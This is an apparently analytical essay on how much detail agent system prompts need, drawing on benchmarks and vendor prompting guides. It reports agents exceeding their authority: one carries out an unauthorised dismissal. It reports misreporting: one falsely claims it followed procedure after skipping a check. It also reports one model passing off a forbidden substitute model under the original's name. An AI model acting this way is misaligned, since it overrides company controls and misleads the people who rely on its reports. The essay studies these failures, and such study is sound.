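Real company policies can be much longer than these. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks at ten fictional companies in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources. Each company has a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, with a median of 37. The requests are short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has to find the handbook among the company's files, work out which parts apply, and use email, chat, a calendar and other services to do the job.

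The researchers made it hard for agents to succeed by relying on general good practice. Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and every task changes details in one of them, such as who may authorise a dismissal, what amount needs a manager's approval, or whether a laboratory result remains valid for six months or twelve. The grading depends on those details, so a model that knows how medical billing usually works still has to look up the company's limit.

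Programs check an average of 12.7 criteria per task, and 28% of them concern things the agent must not do. In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for three departing employees in a calendar that already contains 283 events. Afterwards, the calendar must contain exactly 286 events, and the mailbox must hold the same seven messages as before.

Following the handbook literally isn't always enough. In the same task, the handbook's author has changed the procedure by email, and the request includes an instruction to follow the email if the two conflict.

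Each configuration attempted every task four times, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| Model | Attempts passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5, high reasoning | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% |

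These scores are low partly because an attempt had to meet every criterion to pass. An agent that met each of 12.7 criteria independently 92% of the time would pass about 35% of its attempts. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, the pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 21.5% to about 32% for GPT-5.5. They caution against taking much comfort from these higher rates, because the missed criterion was often an approval or a required hold.

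Their examples support that view. In one, a handbook names two people who can authorise an involuntary dismissal, and a vice-president who is neither of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In every attempt the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the order by revoking the employee's access, requesting final pay and announcing the departure. In one attempt, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none, and went ahead anyway.

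In a finance task, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval. Opus 4.8 found that the approval for a $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. It looked up the analyst's profile, wrongly reasoned that the analyst was the company's finance controller, and cleared the item.

Gemini 3.5 Flash skipped a check required by a pharmacy's handbook, which accepted only laboratory results less than six months old. The result in the file was one day too old, and the date was in the file's name. The model sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly all the failed attempts ended with a similar assurance.

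An agent needs specific details to apply even a sensible high-level instruction. It can't "check that the person giving the order has the authority to give it" without knowing who has the authority. GPT-5.5 was given the names and still failed, which suggests that the problem was acting on the rule, so these failures don't show that the handbooks were too detailed. Panavas and colleagues think that current models treat a handbook as one more source of information, whose influence fades as the task goes on, and they recommend enforcing the most important controls outside the model.

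The study doesn't show how much of each handbook the agents needed, because it didn't test a five-page version with only the decisive names, amounts and dates. Agents might have done better with such a version because they would have had less to keep track of, but its author would have had to know in advance which details the task would depend on.

### What happens when a prompt leaves something out

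A cleaner test would remove information from a question that a model can answer and see how the model responds. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, did roughly this with existing sets of incomplete questions in mathematics, medicine and programming. These are single questions, not agent tasks, but they show what missing information a model can and can't fill in.

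Their method, AGOPS, produces guidelines on what a person should specify when asking a certain kind of question. To develop the guidelines without human volunteers, the researchers used one model to simulate the user. They gave it the incomplete question and the correct answer, which stood in for what a real user would know, and it wrote a fuller question without giving the answer away. A second model then tried to answer that question. An optimisation program repeatedly revised and retested the guidelines, favouring those that led to more correct answers.

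Under the resulting guidelines for programming, the user should state details such as whether the order of a list matters and whether the function may change its input, and should include only necessary constraints.

The table gives the share of correct answers from GPT-4.1-mini:

| Questions | Incomplete | Incomplete, with optimised instructions | Fuller, no guidelines | Fuller, with guidelines | Original complete version |
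|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University and school mathematics (MMLU) | 24.8% | 45.5% | 54.6% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 1.1% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Medicine (MediQ) | 87.7% | 87.9% | 74.9% | 90.4% | 98.6% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 33.9% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 77.0% |

The second column of figures is the most useful for someone writing a system prompt. It shows results for the better of two automatic methods that improve the instructions around a question but leave the question itself incomplete. On the word problems, even the better method reached only 4.2%, because no instruction could supply a missing number. Optimisation also made GPT-4.1-mini guess more often instead of declining to answer, and nearly all its guesses were wrong. It declined 94.6% of the incomplete word problems at first, but only 49.3% or 15.8% after optimisation, depending on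 the method.

A builder could accidentally do the same thing to a refund agent. If the prompt omits the 30-day limit but includes a page encouraging the agent to be decisive, the agent may invent a limit.

Richter and colleagues report that the guidelines raised accuracy by 15.5 to 81.7 points, depending on the test. Those gains are measured against fuller questions written without guidelines, which makes the benefit look larger on the medical test. There, writing fuller questions without guidelines had lowered accuracy from 87.7% to 74.9%, so most of the 15.5-point gain came from recovering that loss. Accuracy with the guidelines was only 2.7 points higher than with the original incomplete questions.

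The writer's access to the correct answers is a bigger concern. The researchers filtered out questions that copied too much from the answer and found no sign of leaks when they inspected the guidelines, but a paraphrased hint could have slipped through. On the programming test, the guided questions did better than the complete originals. Richter and colleagues attribute this to the originals being underspecified themselves, which may be right, but leaked hints would have the same effect. The study also didn't include real users, who might leave things out or get them wrong.

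The loss from missing information doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from comparing the incomplete questions with the complete ones. It also fits *FDE-Gym*, which found that agents did much worse when they had to discover a task's constraints themselves.

Sometimes the agent can ask for missing information. When Richter and colleagues put their guidelines in the system prompt, the model used them as a checklist and questioned the user. After ten turns, this raised success by about 33 points on the incomplete programming tasks and 14 on the word problems. A system prompt can therefore leave out a fact if somebody in the conversation has it and the agent knows to ask. The customer may know whether the lamp smoked, for example, but the shop has to supply its own policy on refunds after 30 days.

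*DETAIL Matters* also found large benefits from specific prompts, though not for every kind of question. Each of its 30 tasks came in three versions, and every step towards vagueness removed "guidance and constraints", so the average length fell from 124 tokens to 57. With no special technique, GPT-4 answered 60% of the vague versions correctly and 83% of the detailed ones, while o3-mini went from 34% to 68%. The benefit depended heavily on the type of task:

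| Type of task | Vague | Moderate | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 45% | 69% | 92% |
| Logic puzzles | 50% | 66% | 86% |
| Code understanding | 48% | 62% | 77% |
| Common sense | 71% | 75% | 79% |
| Decision-making | 52% | 55% | 54% |

The paper treats the first few rows as evidence that guidance helps with procedural problems. But a mathematical problem that loses a constraint may no longer have a single right answer, so some of the 47-point gain could come from restoring information the question needed. Nobody checked the rewritten versions by hand, and another model judged the answers.

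In decision-making, the category closest to an agent's work, detailed prompts did only very slightly better than vague ones, and each category had only six tasks. These results don't really support the paper's suggestion that too much detail may restrict a model's reasoning on open-ended questions. But they are some evidence that the gains from detail in mathematics may not carry over to choices that call for judgment.

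### Focused and exhaustive instructions

Agents can also load detailed instructions for a particular job, called *skills*, only when they need them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model on 86 tasks, each with no skills, with skills selected by people, and with skills the model wrote for itself. Programs checked the results of 7,308 runs.

The selected skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, close to the small effects that Gloaguen and colleagues found for coding agents' instruction files. The software skills probably helped less because models had already learned much more about writing software than about the procedures in the healthcare tasks. Success was lower with skills than without them on 16 of 84 tasks.

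Skills that the models wrote for themselves did not help, with an average change of −1.3 points. This would be expected if instructions help by supplying knowledge the model lacks. A model that writes its own instructions gets more text to read but no new information, and any mistakes it writes down become part of its instructions.

Focused skills with two or three modules did better than comprehensive documentation, which lowered success by 2.9 points. Short step-by-step guidance with a working example also did better than exhaustive coverage. But the benchmark ran each task with only one set of skills, so these comparisons are between different tasks. People may have written the longest documents for the hardest or messiest tasks. A better test would compare a short and a long skill on the same task.

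An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly about the benchmark defends some edge-case rules. It argues that skills written by a model tend to cover the main path and miss the exceptions, and that a skill's value comes from those exceptions and the few things a team does differently from everyone else. This is compatible with the finding about focused skills, because a short document can consist mostly of exceptions if its author leaves out what the model would do anyway. For example, the rule that even gold members get no compensation unless they ask for it is worth writing down, but a reminder to greet the customer politely probably isn't.

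The gains may be smaller in everyday use. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), almost all the evidence for skills comes from tests in which somebody has already picked the right skill for the task. An agent at work has to choose from whatever skills are installed, and it may also carry over memories from earlier jobs. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) also warns against comparing *SkillsBench* scores across versions, because the tasks have changed. It used the 87 tasks of version 1.1, only 79 of which appeared in an earlier set of 86.

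### Order, cost and consistency

The clearest reason to add detail is that the agent lacks information it needs, but some rules are worth writing even when the agent could have decided sensibly without them.

Detailed rules can help when the order of the steps affects the result. In the *τ-bench* shop, the agent can use the exchange tool only once per order. If it exchanges a shirt as soon as the customer mentions it, it can't later exchange shoes from the same order. The policy therefore requires the agent to find out every item the customer wants to exchange before using the tool. Likewise, the phone company's manual requires a restart after resetting the network settings, because the reset has no effect until then.

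Other sequences are only habits, such as "Look up the order before you ask any question." That rule may be convenient, but little goes wrong if the agent asks first. Even where the sequence matters, giving the agent a fact might be enough. An agent that knows the exchange tool works only once has a good reason to ask whether the customer wants to exchange anything else before using it. The shop's policy gives both the fact and the instruction, which seems prudent when a mistake can't be undone.

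A rule can also be worthwhile because deviating from it is expensive. Suppose a second approval costs a company $5 in staff time. For a $7,500 payment, the approval pays for itself if it prevents one wrongful payment in 1,500. For a $50 payment, it would have to prevent one in ten. This is why the $5,000 threshold in the finance handbook makes sense, and a firm rule is safer than asking the agent to judge each time whether an approval is needed. The rule may still fail if the agent decides who counts as a manager, as the analyst's $7,500 item shows.

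Finally, a company may want the same answer in every similar case. Suppose an agent using its own judgment grants 80% of refund requests made on day 31. Two customers with identical requests would then get different answers 32% of the time. If the prompt sets a firm limit and the agent follows it 98% of the time, the figure falls to about 4%. Either decision might be reasonable for a single customer, but a customer who is refused will want to know why someone with the same request got a refund.

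Some evidence suggests that keeping detailed rules in view makes agents more consistent. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on *τ-bench*. Before the agent responded to a customer, other model calls picked out the relevant rules and tools and added them to the message, along with the customer's earlier requests. Compared with ordinary tool use, the average success rate rose from 42.4% to 47.2% on the airline tasks but fell from 60.5% to 58.3% on the shop tasks. Because there are more than twice as many shop tasks, both methods succeeded in about 55% of all runs.

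The difference was larger on a stricter measure, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts, where Mishra and colleagues report a lead of 12.7% over ordinary tool use. The reminders seem to have made the agent's successes more repeatable but not more frequent. But the system also encouraged the agent to ask follow-up questions before acting, so the restated rules may not explain the whole improvement.

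Consistency is valuable only if the rule is good. An agent that follows the seven-step refund prompt is consistent, but it wrongly refuses a refund to every customer whose lamp is smoking.

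## Do stronger models need fewer rules?

Stronger models seem to need fewer rules that correct mistakes, because they make fewer mistakes. It's less clear that they need fewer rules overall. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers to shorten old prompts for their newest models, but they keep publishing new instructions for those models' new behaviors. Independent tests often find that extra instructions help strong models less than weaker ones, though there are exceptions in both directions.

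The argument for fewer rules is that people write them to correct one model's mistakes, which a stronger model may make less often. Suppose the shop's first refund agent accepted almost any report of a fault, so the shop added the rule to refuse claims without a photograph. Without the rule, the agent would pay six false claims in every hundred. The rule stops five of them but turns away two honest customers, so it prevents three more mistakes than it causes. A newer model would pay only one false claim without the rule. The same rule stops that one but still turns away two honest customers, so it now causes one more mistake than it prevents.

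This doesn't always happen. A stronger model may also apply the rule more sensibly, for instance by accepting the receipt from the waste site in place of a photograph, so the rule does less harm. Stronger models can also follow longer lists of rules. Only a test can show whether the rule's benefit or its harm shrinks faster.

### The prompting inversion

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave the same rules to three OpenAI models and called the result a "prompting inversion". The models answered questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked the model to think step by step. The most restrictive prompt also asked for step-by-step work, but it described the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and required it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without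 outside common sense.

| Model and number of problems | Question only | Step by step | Step by step, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Compared with the plain step-by-step prompt, the rules seem to raise GPT-4o-mini's score by two points and GPT-4o's by four, but lower GPT-5's by about two. Khan attributes this to the rules preventing bad assumptions by GPT-4o but good ones by GPT-5. In one problem, a lemonade stand sells 15 cups at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the rules, GPT-5 responded that the price might mean $2 a cup or $30 for the day, and declined to give a total. In another, a $40 shirt is 25% off, with a further 10% off the sale price. GPT-5 worked out the sale price of $30 and stopped there, because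 the problem hadn't stated that number.

The evidence that the rules hurt GPT-5 is fairly strong. GPT-5 got 31 fewer problems right with the rules than with the plain step-by-step prompt, a gap that chance would produce about once in 200 times. The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is much weaker, because the gain comes from four problems out of 100. If the rules made no difference, all four would favor the same prompt one time in eight.

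Khan's examples don't strengthen the case for a gain. Khan discusses four GPT-4o problems in detail, and the model also answered two of them correctly without the rules. A third problem gives the sequence 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 but describes a pattern that those numbers don't follow. The next term would be 17 based on the numbers and 18 based on the description, but Khan counts 17 as an error and 18 as a success for the rules. There is also some doubt about which model produced the GPT-5 scores, because Khan names a preview version dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

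The experiment shows that one set of rules made one model, GPT-5, perform worse than a plain request to think step by step did. GPT-5 gave 1,238 correct answers both with the rules and with the bare question. The experiment doesn't establish that the same rules helped the earlier models, which an inversion would also require.

The ban on common sense is also an unusually bad rule, because it applies to every problem and word problems depend on common sense. GPT-5's mistakes seem to come from following the rule, which fits OpenAI's remark that the model follows instructions very closely. If so, a stronger model may need more accurate rules, not necessarily fewer. Khan suggests a milder wording, "Use common sense unless it conflicts with explicit problem statements", but didn't test it. The tests used single questions, so they don't show how the rules would affect an agent over many steps.

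### What Anthropic removed from Claude Code

Claude Code is the best-known example from a working agent. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed more than 80% of the agent's system prompt for its newest models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations.

The company had trimmed the prompt before, but by much less. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), the September 2025 release cut the visible prompt from 188 lines to 169. Some of the deleted lines looked like quick fixes for problems the new model no longer had.

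Shihipar's post shows one rule before and after the larger cut. The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was sometimes wrong, because a user might want more comments and very complex code might need a long explanation. It accepted those errors because older models wrote so many incorrect comments without the rule. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it, and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom".

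| Where Claude is adding code | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A file with a long comment on every function | One short line at most | A long comment, like the others |
| A file with almost no comments | Usually no comment | Usually no comment |
| A very complex function in that same file | One short line at most | Few comments, unless Claude judges that this function needs more |
| A new project with no code yet | Usually no comment | Nothing to match, so Claude decides |

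The new rule is better in the first row, and it also covers naming and style, which the old one didn't. But it is still a rule, and the third row shows that matching the surrounding code can give the wrong answer in one of the cases that led Anthropic to drop the old wording. The improvement depends on the model knowing when to depart from the surrounding code, which Anthropic trusts it to do on the grounds that newer models have better judgment.

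Anthropic moved some of the missing 80% elsewhere. It put the detailed instructions on verifying and reviewing code into skills that Claude loads when it needs them, and the instructions for using tools into the descriptions of those tools. Claude also now has to search for the full definitions of some tools before it can use them. A simple task therefore starts with much less text, but on a task that calls for a code review, Claude may still read many of the same instructions later.

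In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Shihipar and Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, about the change. Wu said that older models still receive the full system prompt, so Anthropic evidently believes they need it. She also described rules that were true in about 90% of cases and confused the model in the other 10%. Under one rule, Claude always had to verify changes to the user interface, which makes sense for a new checkout page but not for a corrected spelling mistake. The team reworded the rule to ask for a test run after larger changes, but Wu immediately questioned that version too because it doesn't define "larger".

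Wu said in the interview that the team mainly measures capability, meaning whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests when given the code and a full description of the task. Comments don't affect whether code passes its tests, so the coding evaluations could have shown "no measurable loss" even if the new comment rule was worse than the old one. Anthropic is building separate tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue, but Wu said that these don't yet cover everything.

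### New rules for new habits

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* shows why prompts might not keep getting shorter. It recommends deleting instructions such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task". Opus 5 already checks its work, so the instruction makes it check too much, which adds cost without improving the result.

In the same guide, Anthropic then supplies new sample instructions to limit four habits of Opus 5. The model writes longer replies than earlier Opus models, tells the user more about what it is doing, and hands work to other agents more readily. It also sometimes adds steps that nobody requested. One of the sample instructions limits delegation to large tasks that can run independently and forbids the model from using another agent to check its own work.

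A stronger model can also make an existing rule more restrictive by following it more literally. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is very good at finding bugs, but if a prompt tells it to report only severe ones, it might follow that instruction literally and report fewer. The company recommends asking for every bug and filtering the list afterwards.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends general instructions over prescriptive steps, because Claude's reasoning is often better than a plan a person would write. But it also calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of an answer. Shihipar's post warns that examples limit what the newest models try. Both could be right, since a builder may want a fixed format but an original solution.

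On the same page, Anthropic tells developers of agents that handle payments or financial records to copy a block of about 270 words exactly. Much of the block is firm prohibitions. Claude must never send a payment itself, even if a person claims to have approved it. It also must not write a message in someone's name that hides their absence from people who rely on them. The ban on payments is close to an invariant, but the rule about absences looks like an edge-case rule, and Anthropic recommends it for its most capable models. The company also warns that the block can change how Claude handles ordinary work, and tells developers to test it.

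The Decoder reports Shihipar's view that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, that prompts grew longer as models became better at understanding them, and that they are now getting shorter again. If this is right, prompts could get longer again with the next model.

### OpenAI's advice from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's advice has changed in a similar way. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the result and letting the model choose how to reach it. Older prompts often specified too much of the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track. With GPT-5.5, the company says, that much detail can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution, or make its answers mechanical.

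One of the example prompts in OpenAI's guide would suit the refund agent. It asks the model to resolve the customer's problem and defines success as a decision that follows from the policy and the account data, with any permitted action completed before the agent replies. If evidence is missing, the agent asks for the smallest missing piece. OpenAI contrasts this with a prompt that tells the model to inspect one thing, then another, compare every field, consider every possible exception, and only then choose a tool. The guide advises keeping words such as "always" and "never" for true invariants. For judgment calls, such as whether to search again, it suggests giving the model a basis for deciding.

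OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal tests of coding agents, while cutting tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional, says that results will vary, and tells developers to check any change on their own tasks.

The guide doesn't give the original scores, the number of runs or the prompts. It also doesn't specify whether the 10–15% gain is relative or in percentage points. An agent that scored 60 out of 100 could have risen to 66–69 if the gain is relative, or to 70–75 if it is in points. The advice covers repeated instructions, examples and wordy tool descriptions together, so removing edge-case rules may account for little of the gain.

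OpenAI still recommends giving GPT-5.6 facts about the field, hard limits, a definition of success, and the points at which it needs approval. Approval points matter more than before because the model is quicker to act by itself. The guide offers a three-paragraph policy that separates requests for an explanation from requests for a change, and requires confirmation before purchases or destructive actions. OpenAI warns against repeating "ask first" in several places, because the model may then ask permission for harmless steps.

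The guide to GPT-6.2 is more detailed about particular behaviours. OpenAI gives sample instructions for writing, finishing tasks, coding and designing web pages, each addressing a behaviour it has seen in these models. The coding sample includes instructions to reuse existing code where possible, add tests only in listed circumstances, and avoid making code shorter at the expense of readability.

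Several samples deal with a model that stops too early. When the user's intention is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for approval. Cursor reported similar behavior in GPT-5 more than a year earlier, so greater capability hasn't removed the need to tell the model to keep going. Two of the samples contain the same long sentence about not stopping, so a builder who pasted in both would go against OpenAI's earlier advice to state each instruction once.

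OpenAI tells developers to use one of these samples only if they recognise the problem in their own application, so developers can still start from a short prompt. But the samples aren't evidence that OpenAI expects its strongest models to need only a goal.

### Unneeded or harmful?

If a developer deletes a rule and the score stays the same, the rule was probably unnecessary for the tasks in the test. Deleting a harmful rule would raise the score. Anthropic reports no loss, so apart from the saving in cost, its result supports only the claim that the deleted rules were unnecessary. OpenAI reports higher scores, but for a bundle of changes that it doesn't fully describe.

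Both companies tested their own products, mostly on coding, and both have an interest in showing that their newest models need less help. Neither has published the full set of prompts and evaluations. Willison told the Claude Code team that he still has to intercept the agent's traffic to read its prompt.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, come closest to an independent check. They ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard programming tasks in two releases of Claude Code. With the release from September 2025, long before Anthropic's large cut, it solved 34 tasks. With a release from a year later, it solved 36, 35 and 35 in three runs.

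The older release did not do noticeably worse, even though it ran without extended thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), which normally helps. So the old instructions don't seem to have harmed Opus 5 much on these tasks. However, the two releases also differ in their tools, and 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

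Liu and Han also ran the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in three harnesses, which they define as including the system prompt, the tools and the handling of long conversations. In measurements with another model, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of text with every step, and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent sent about 800. On the hard tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 in Claude Code and 37 in the minimal harness. On 391 other tasks, Claude Code led by 95.1% to 93.1%, but the difference wasn't significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

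Claude Code's longer instructions gave the weakest model in the study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no visible advantage, which doesn't fit the idea that weaker models need more instructions. The model solved 15 and 13 of the hard tasks in the minimal harness, compared with 11 and 10 in Claude Code. On the larger set, the minimal harness was 1.8 points ahead (90% interval −1.1 to 4.7). These differences may be due to chance, and the harnesses differ in much more than their prompts.

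There is also slight direct evidence that a system prompt can hurt performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who had a program improve a simple coding agent and then measured what each addition contributed. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and new tools added 3.3, while the new system prompt by itself lowered the score by 2.3. That drop could easily be noise, since Liu and Han cite a study in which ten identical runs of one coding agent differed by up to 6 points.

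Deleting part of a prompt can also do damage that the score doesn't show. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to make a language model answer requests faster. When the researchers removed the prompt's list of possible changes, GPT-5.4 explored fewer ideas and its score fell. Claude Opus 4.7's overall speed-up went from 2.25 times to 2.54 times, which the paper treats as no change, but Opus broke the rules much more often. For example, the prompt allowed it to compress the model it was given but not to use a version that somebody else had compressed, and Opus substituted such a version under the original model's name.

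An instruction can also matter for one strong model but not for another. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) tested agents that assign standard diagnosis codes to medical notes. The researchers deleted one mandatory instruction, about the order in which to handle codes for the external cause of an injury or illness, and left everything else unchanged. They scored the agents by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an agent misses codes or adds wrong ones.

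| Model and type of code | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, rare codes | 0.267 | 0.241 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, uncommon codes | 0.357 | 0.385 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, common codes | 0.318 | 0.316 |
| GPT-5.2, common codes | 0.322 | 0.091 |

Opus's scores hardly changed. GPT-5.2's scores also stayed about the same on rare and uncommon codes, but fell by more than two thirds on common ones. With the instruction, the two models had scored almost the same on common codes, so a builder couldn't have predicted from their general ability which one depended on the rule.

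### Weak, middling and strong models

Other studies give the same kind of help to weaker and stronger models, and several support the hypothesis. *MAPLE* (2026) gives phone-operating agents a playbook of explicit rules learned from experience. The playbook helped lightweight and mid-tier models such as Gemini-3-Flash, but its benefit shrank for frontier models, and it sometimes made them worse. The researchers think that strong models succeed in unusual cases by exploring an app until they find a way forward, and that the rules cut this exploration short.

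*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 72 runs in which a strong model wrote code, rules and procedures for a weaker one. The tasks tested reasoning about what other people believe. The help was most useful where the weaker model made errors that a rule could correct. Stronger models made fewer such errors, and the help carried more risk of disrupting answers that were already right. The help was also limited because the hardest questions, such as those about layers of deception, were difficult to reduce to rules.

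*Geist in the Machine* (2026), a tutoring study, swapped prompts between a weak Qwen model and a stronger model, Claude Haiku. About 300 lines of detailed instructions tuned for Qwen helped that model but badly damaged Haiku's performance. Edits tuned for Haiku, which mostly gave the model permission to do things, didn't harm Qwen but didn't help it much either. This asymmetry fits the hypothesis that stronger models need fewer rules, and the paper suggests that beyond some point more elaborate prompts harm a capable model. However, instructions fitted to one model's failures might do badly on any other model, stronger or not. A fairer test would also try the 300 lines on a different weak model.

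The weakest models may benefit less from rules than mid-level ones, because a model has to understand a rule to use it. In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), models wrote *maqamat*, a classical Arabic form of rhymed prose. Adding examples improved GPT-4o most and made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini, while structured prompts and examples destabilised the weaker open models. Pándy and colleagues found that rules helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but hurt a much smaller model. This would explain why both very weak and very strong models sometimes do better with less text. The long air traffic script also lowered the average across nine models, most of them small, so over-specification isn't only a problem for leading models.

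*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear exception to the pattern. Two elaborate prompting methods improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both methods made GPT-5-mini far more likely to give up or ask for clarification. These prompts taught a way of reasoning and didn't forbid particular actions, so they aren't restrictive in the same sense as Khan's rules, but a builder who assumed that the strongest model always does best with the simplest prompt would still have chosen the wrong one here.

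### Guidance on an easy route and a hard one

The amount of help a model needs also depends on the task. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop at Delft University of Technology in which 226 students wrote prompts for a model that planned a robot's path around a grid with 18 obstacles. A shared system prompt already gave the model the map and the movement rules. The students used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering.

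In the easiest task, the robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order. Flash-Lite produced a faultless plan for 18.7% of the students' prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 55.7%. Nearly half the prompts for Flash-Lite spelled out a route step by step, which left the model little to do except copy it. These prompts tended to result in fewer penalties (a correlation of −0.44). The team had found in its own trials that Gemini 2.5 Pro could often solve this task from a plain description.

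In the hardest task, the robot had to visit four checkpoints in a fixed order without visiting any cell twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a faultless plan for only 21.6% of the prompts. The team compared a plain description with one that added directions, such as approaching checkpoint A from the top and B from the bottom. With the added directions, the average score over ten runs rose from 355 to 650 out of 1,000, and the model used about half as many tokens. Scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance, although the team found that more guidance generally led to better plans.

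The students' prompts changed too. For the hardest task, only 3.2% wrote out a full route, while 37.1% gave a few points along the way and 23.4% gave a general strategy, such as moving in a spiral. Strategies were associated with somewhat fewer errors. But the instructors had told the students after the first task that the reasoning model needed less detail, and later recommended hints for harder problems, so it is unclear whether the students would have changed their prompts without this advice.

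Repeating rules that were already in the system prompt correlated with more errors for Flash-Lite but fewer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both of the easier tasks. The Pro result doesn't fit OpenAI's advice against repetition. However, the team tested 44 correlations, so about two would look significant by chance, and the students who repeated rules may have been more careful and written better prompts in other ways.

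The hint about A and B differs from Khan's ban on common sense because it narrows the search without dictating each move and gives the model something it struggled to find by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro had more use for guidance on the last task than on the first, although it was the same model. Builders tend to give stronger models harder jobs, so a new model may no longer need the old instructions but may need others for its new work.

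## How can a builder decide which rules to keep and where to put them?

A builder can sort a prompt line by line, keeping the facts that the agent can't infer and moving rules without exceptions into code if a program can check them. A line that prescribes one action for very different situations should usually give a reason or a condition instead. The builder should remove old fixes unless a test shows that they still help. Tests of two systems from 2026 support moving some rules out of the prompt, but one system made conversations take more than five times as long. The other stopped every forbidden action it covered, but it seems to have made an agent for an online shop less successful.

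### Sorting a ten-line prompt

An invented hotel uses this prompt for its booking agent:

> You take bookings for a small hotel. Follow these rules exactly.
>
> 1. Check-in starts at 3 p.m. and check-out is by 11 a.m.
> 2. Guests can cancel free of charge until 48 hours before check-in. After that, they pay for one night.
> 3. Never charge a card before the guest has agreed to the total price.
> 4. Never put more than four people in a room.
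> 5. Ask for the dates, number of guests, name and phone number, in that order.
> 6. Always offer the cheapest available room first.
> 7. Refuse all requests for late check-out.
> 8. Do not mention the swimming pool.
> 9. Repeat the dates to the guest twice before you book.
> 10. For groups of more than eight, take a 20% deposit, get a list of names two weeks ahead, offer the set dinner menu and reserve a space for the coach.

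Each line in a prompt is a fact, an invariant (a rule without exceptions), a judgment or a leftover fix. A *judgment* line prescribes one action even though the right action depends on the guest. A *leftover fix* was added to correct an old failure and may no longer be needed.

| Line | Kind | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check-in and check-out times | Fact | Keep |
| 2. Cancellation terms | Fact | Keep |
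| 3. No charge before agreement | Invariant | Move to code, and keep a reminder |
| 4. Four people per room | Invariant | Move to the booking tool |
| 5. Order of questions | Judgment | Delete, and have the tool require all four details |
| 6. Cheapest room first | Judgment | Rewrite |
| 7. No late check-out | Judgment | Rewrite |
| 8. Silence about the pool | Leftover fix | Delete |
| 9. Dates repeated twice | Leftover fix | Test, then keep or delete |
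| 10. Group procedure | Fact | Move to a separate file |

The builder needs to know why each rule is there to recognize when it is out of date. For example, a hotel might ban its agent from mentioning the pool while it is empty for repairs. If the rule stays in the prompt after the pool reopens, the agent still can't tell a family that the hotel has one.

The ban on late check-out began after one guest stayed until 4 p.m. and the next guests had to wait in the lobby. It prevents a repeat, but it also prevents late check-out for guests whose rooms will be empty that night. The new rule should depend on whether somebody else is about to arrive. Similarly, the cheapest room suits many guests, but not a guest in a wheelchair if that room is in the attic.

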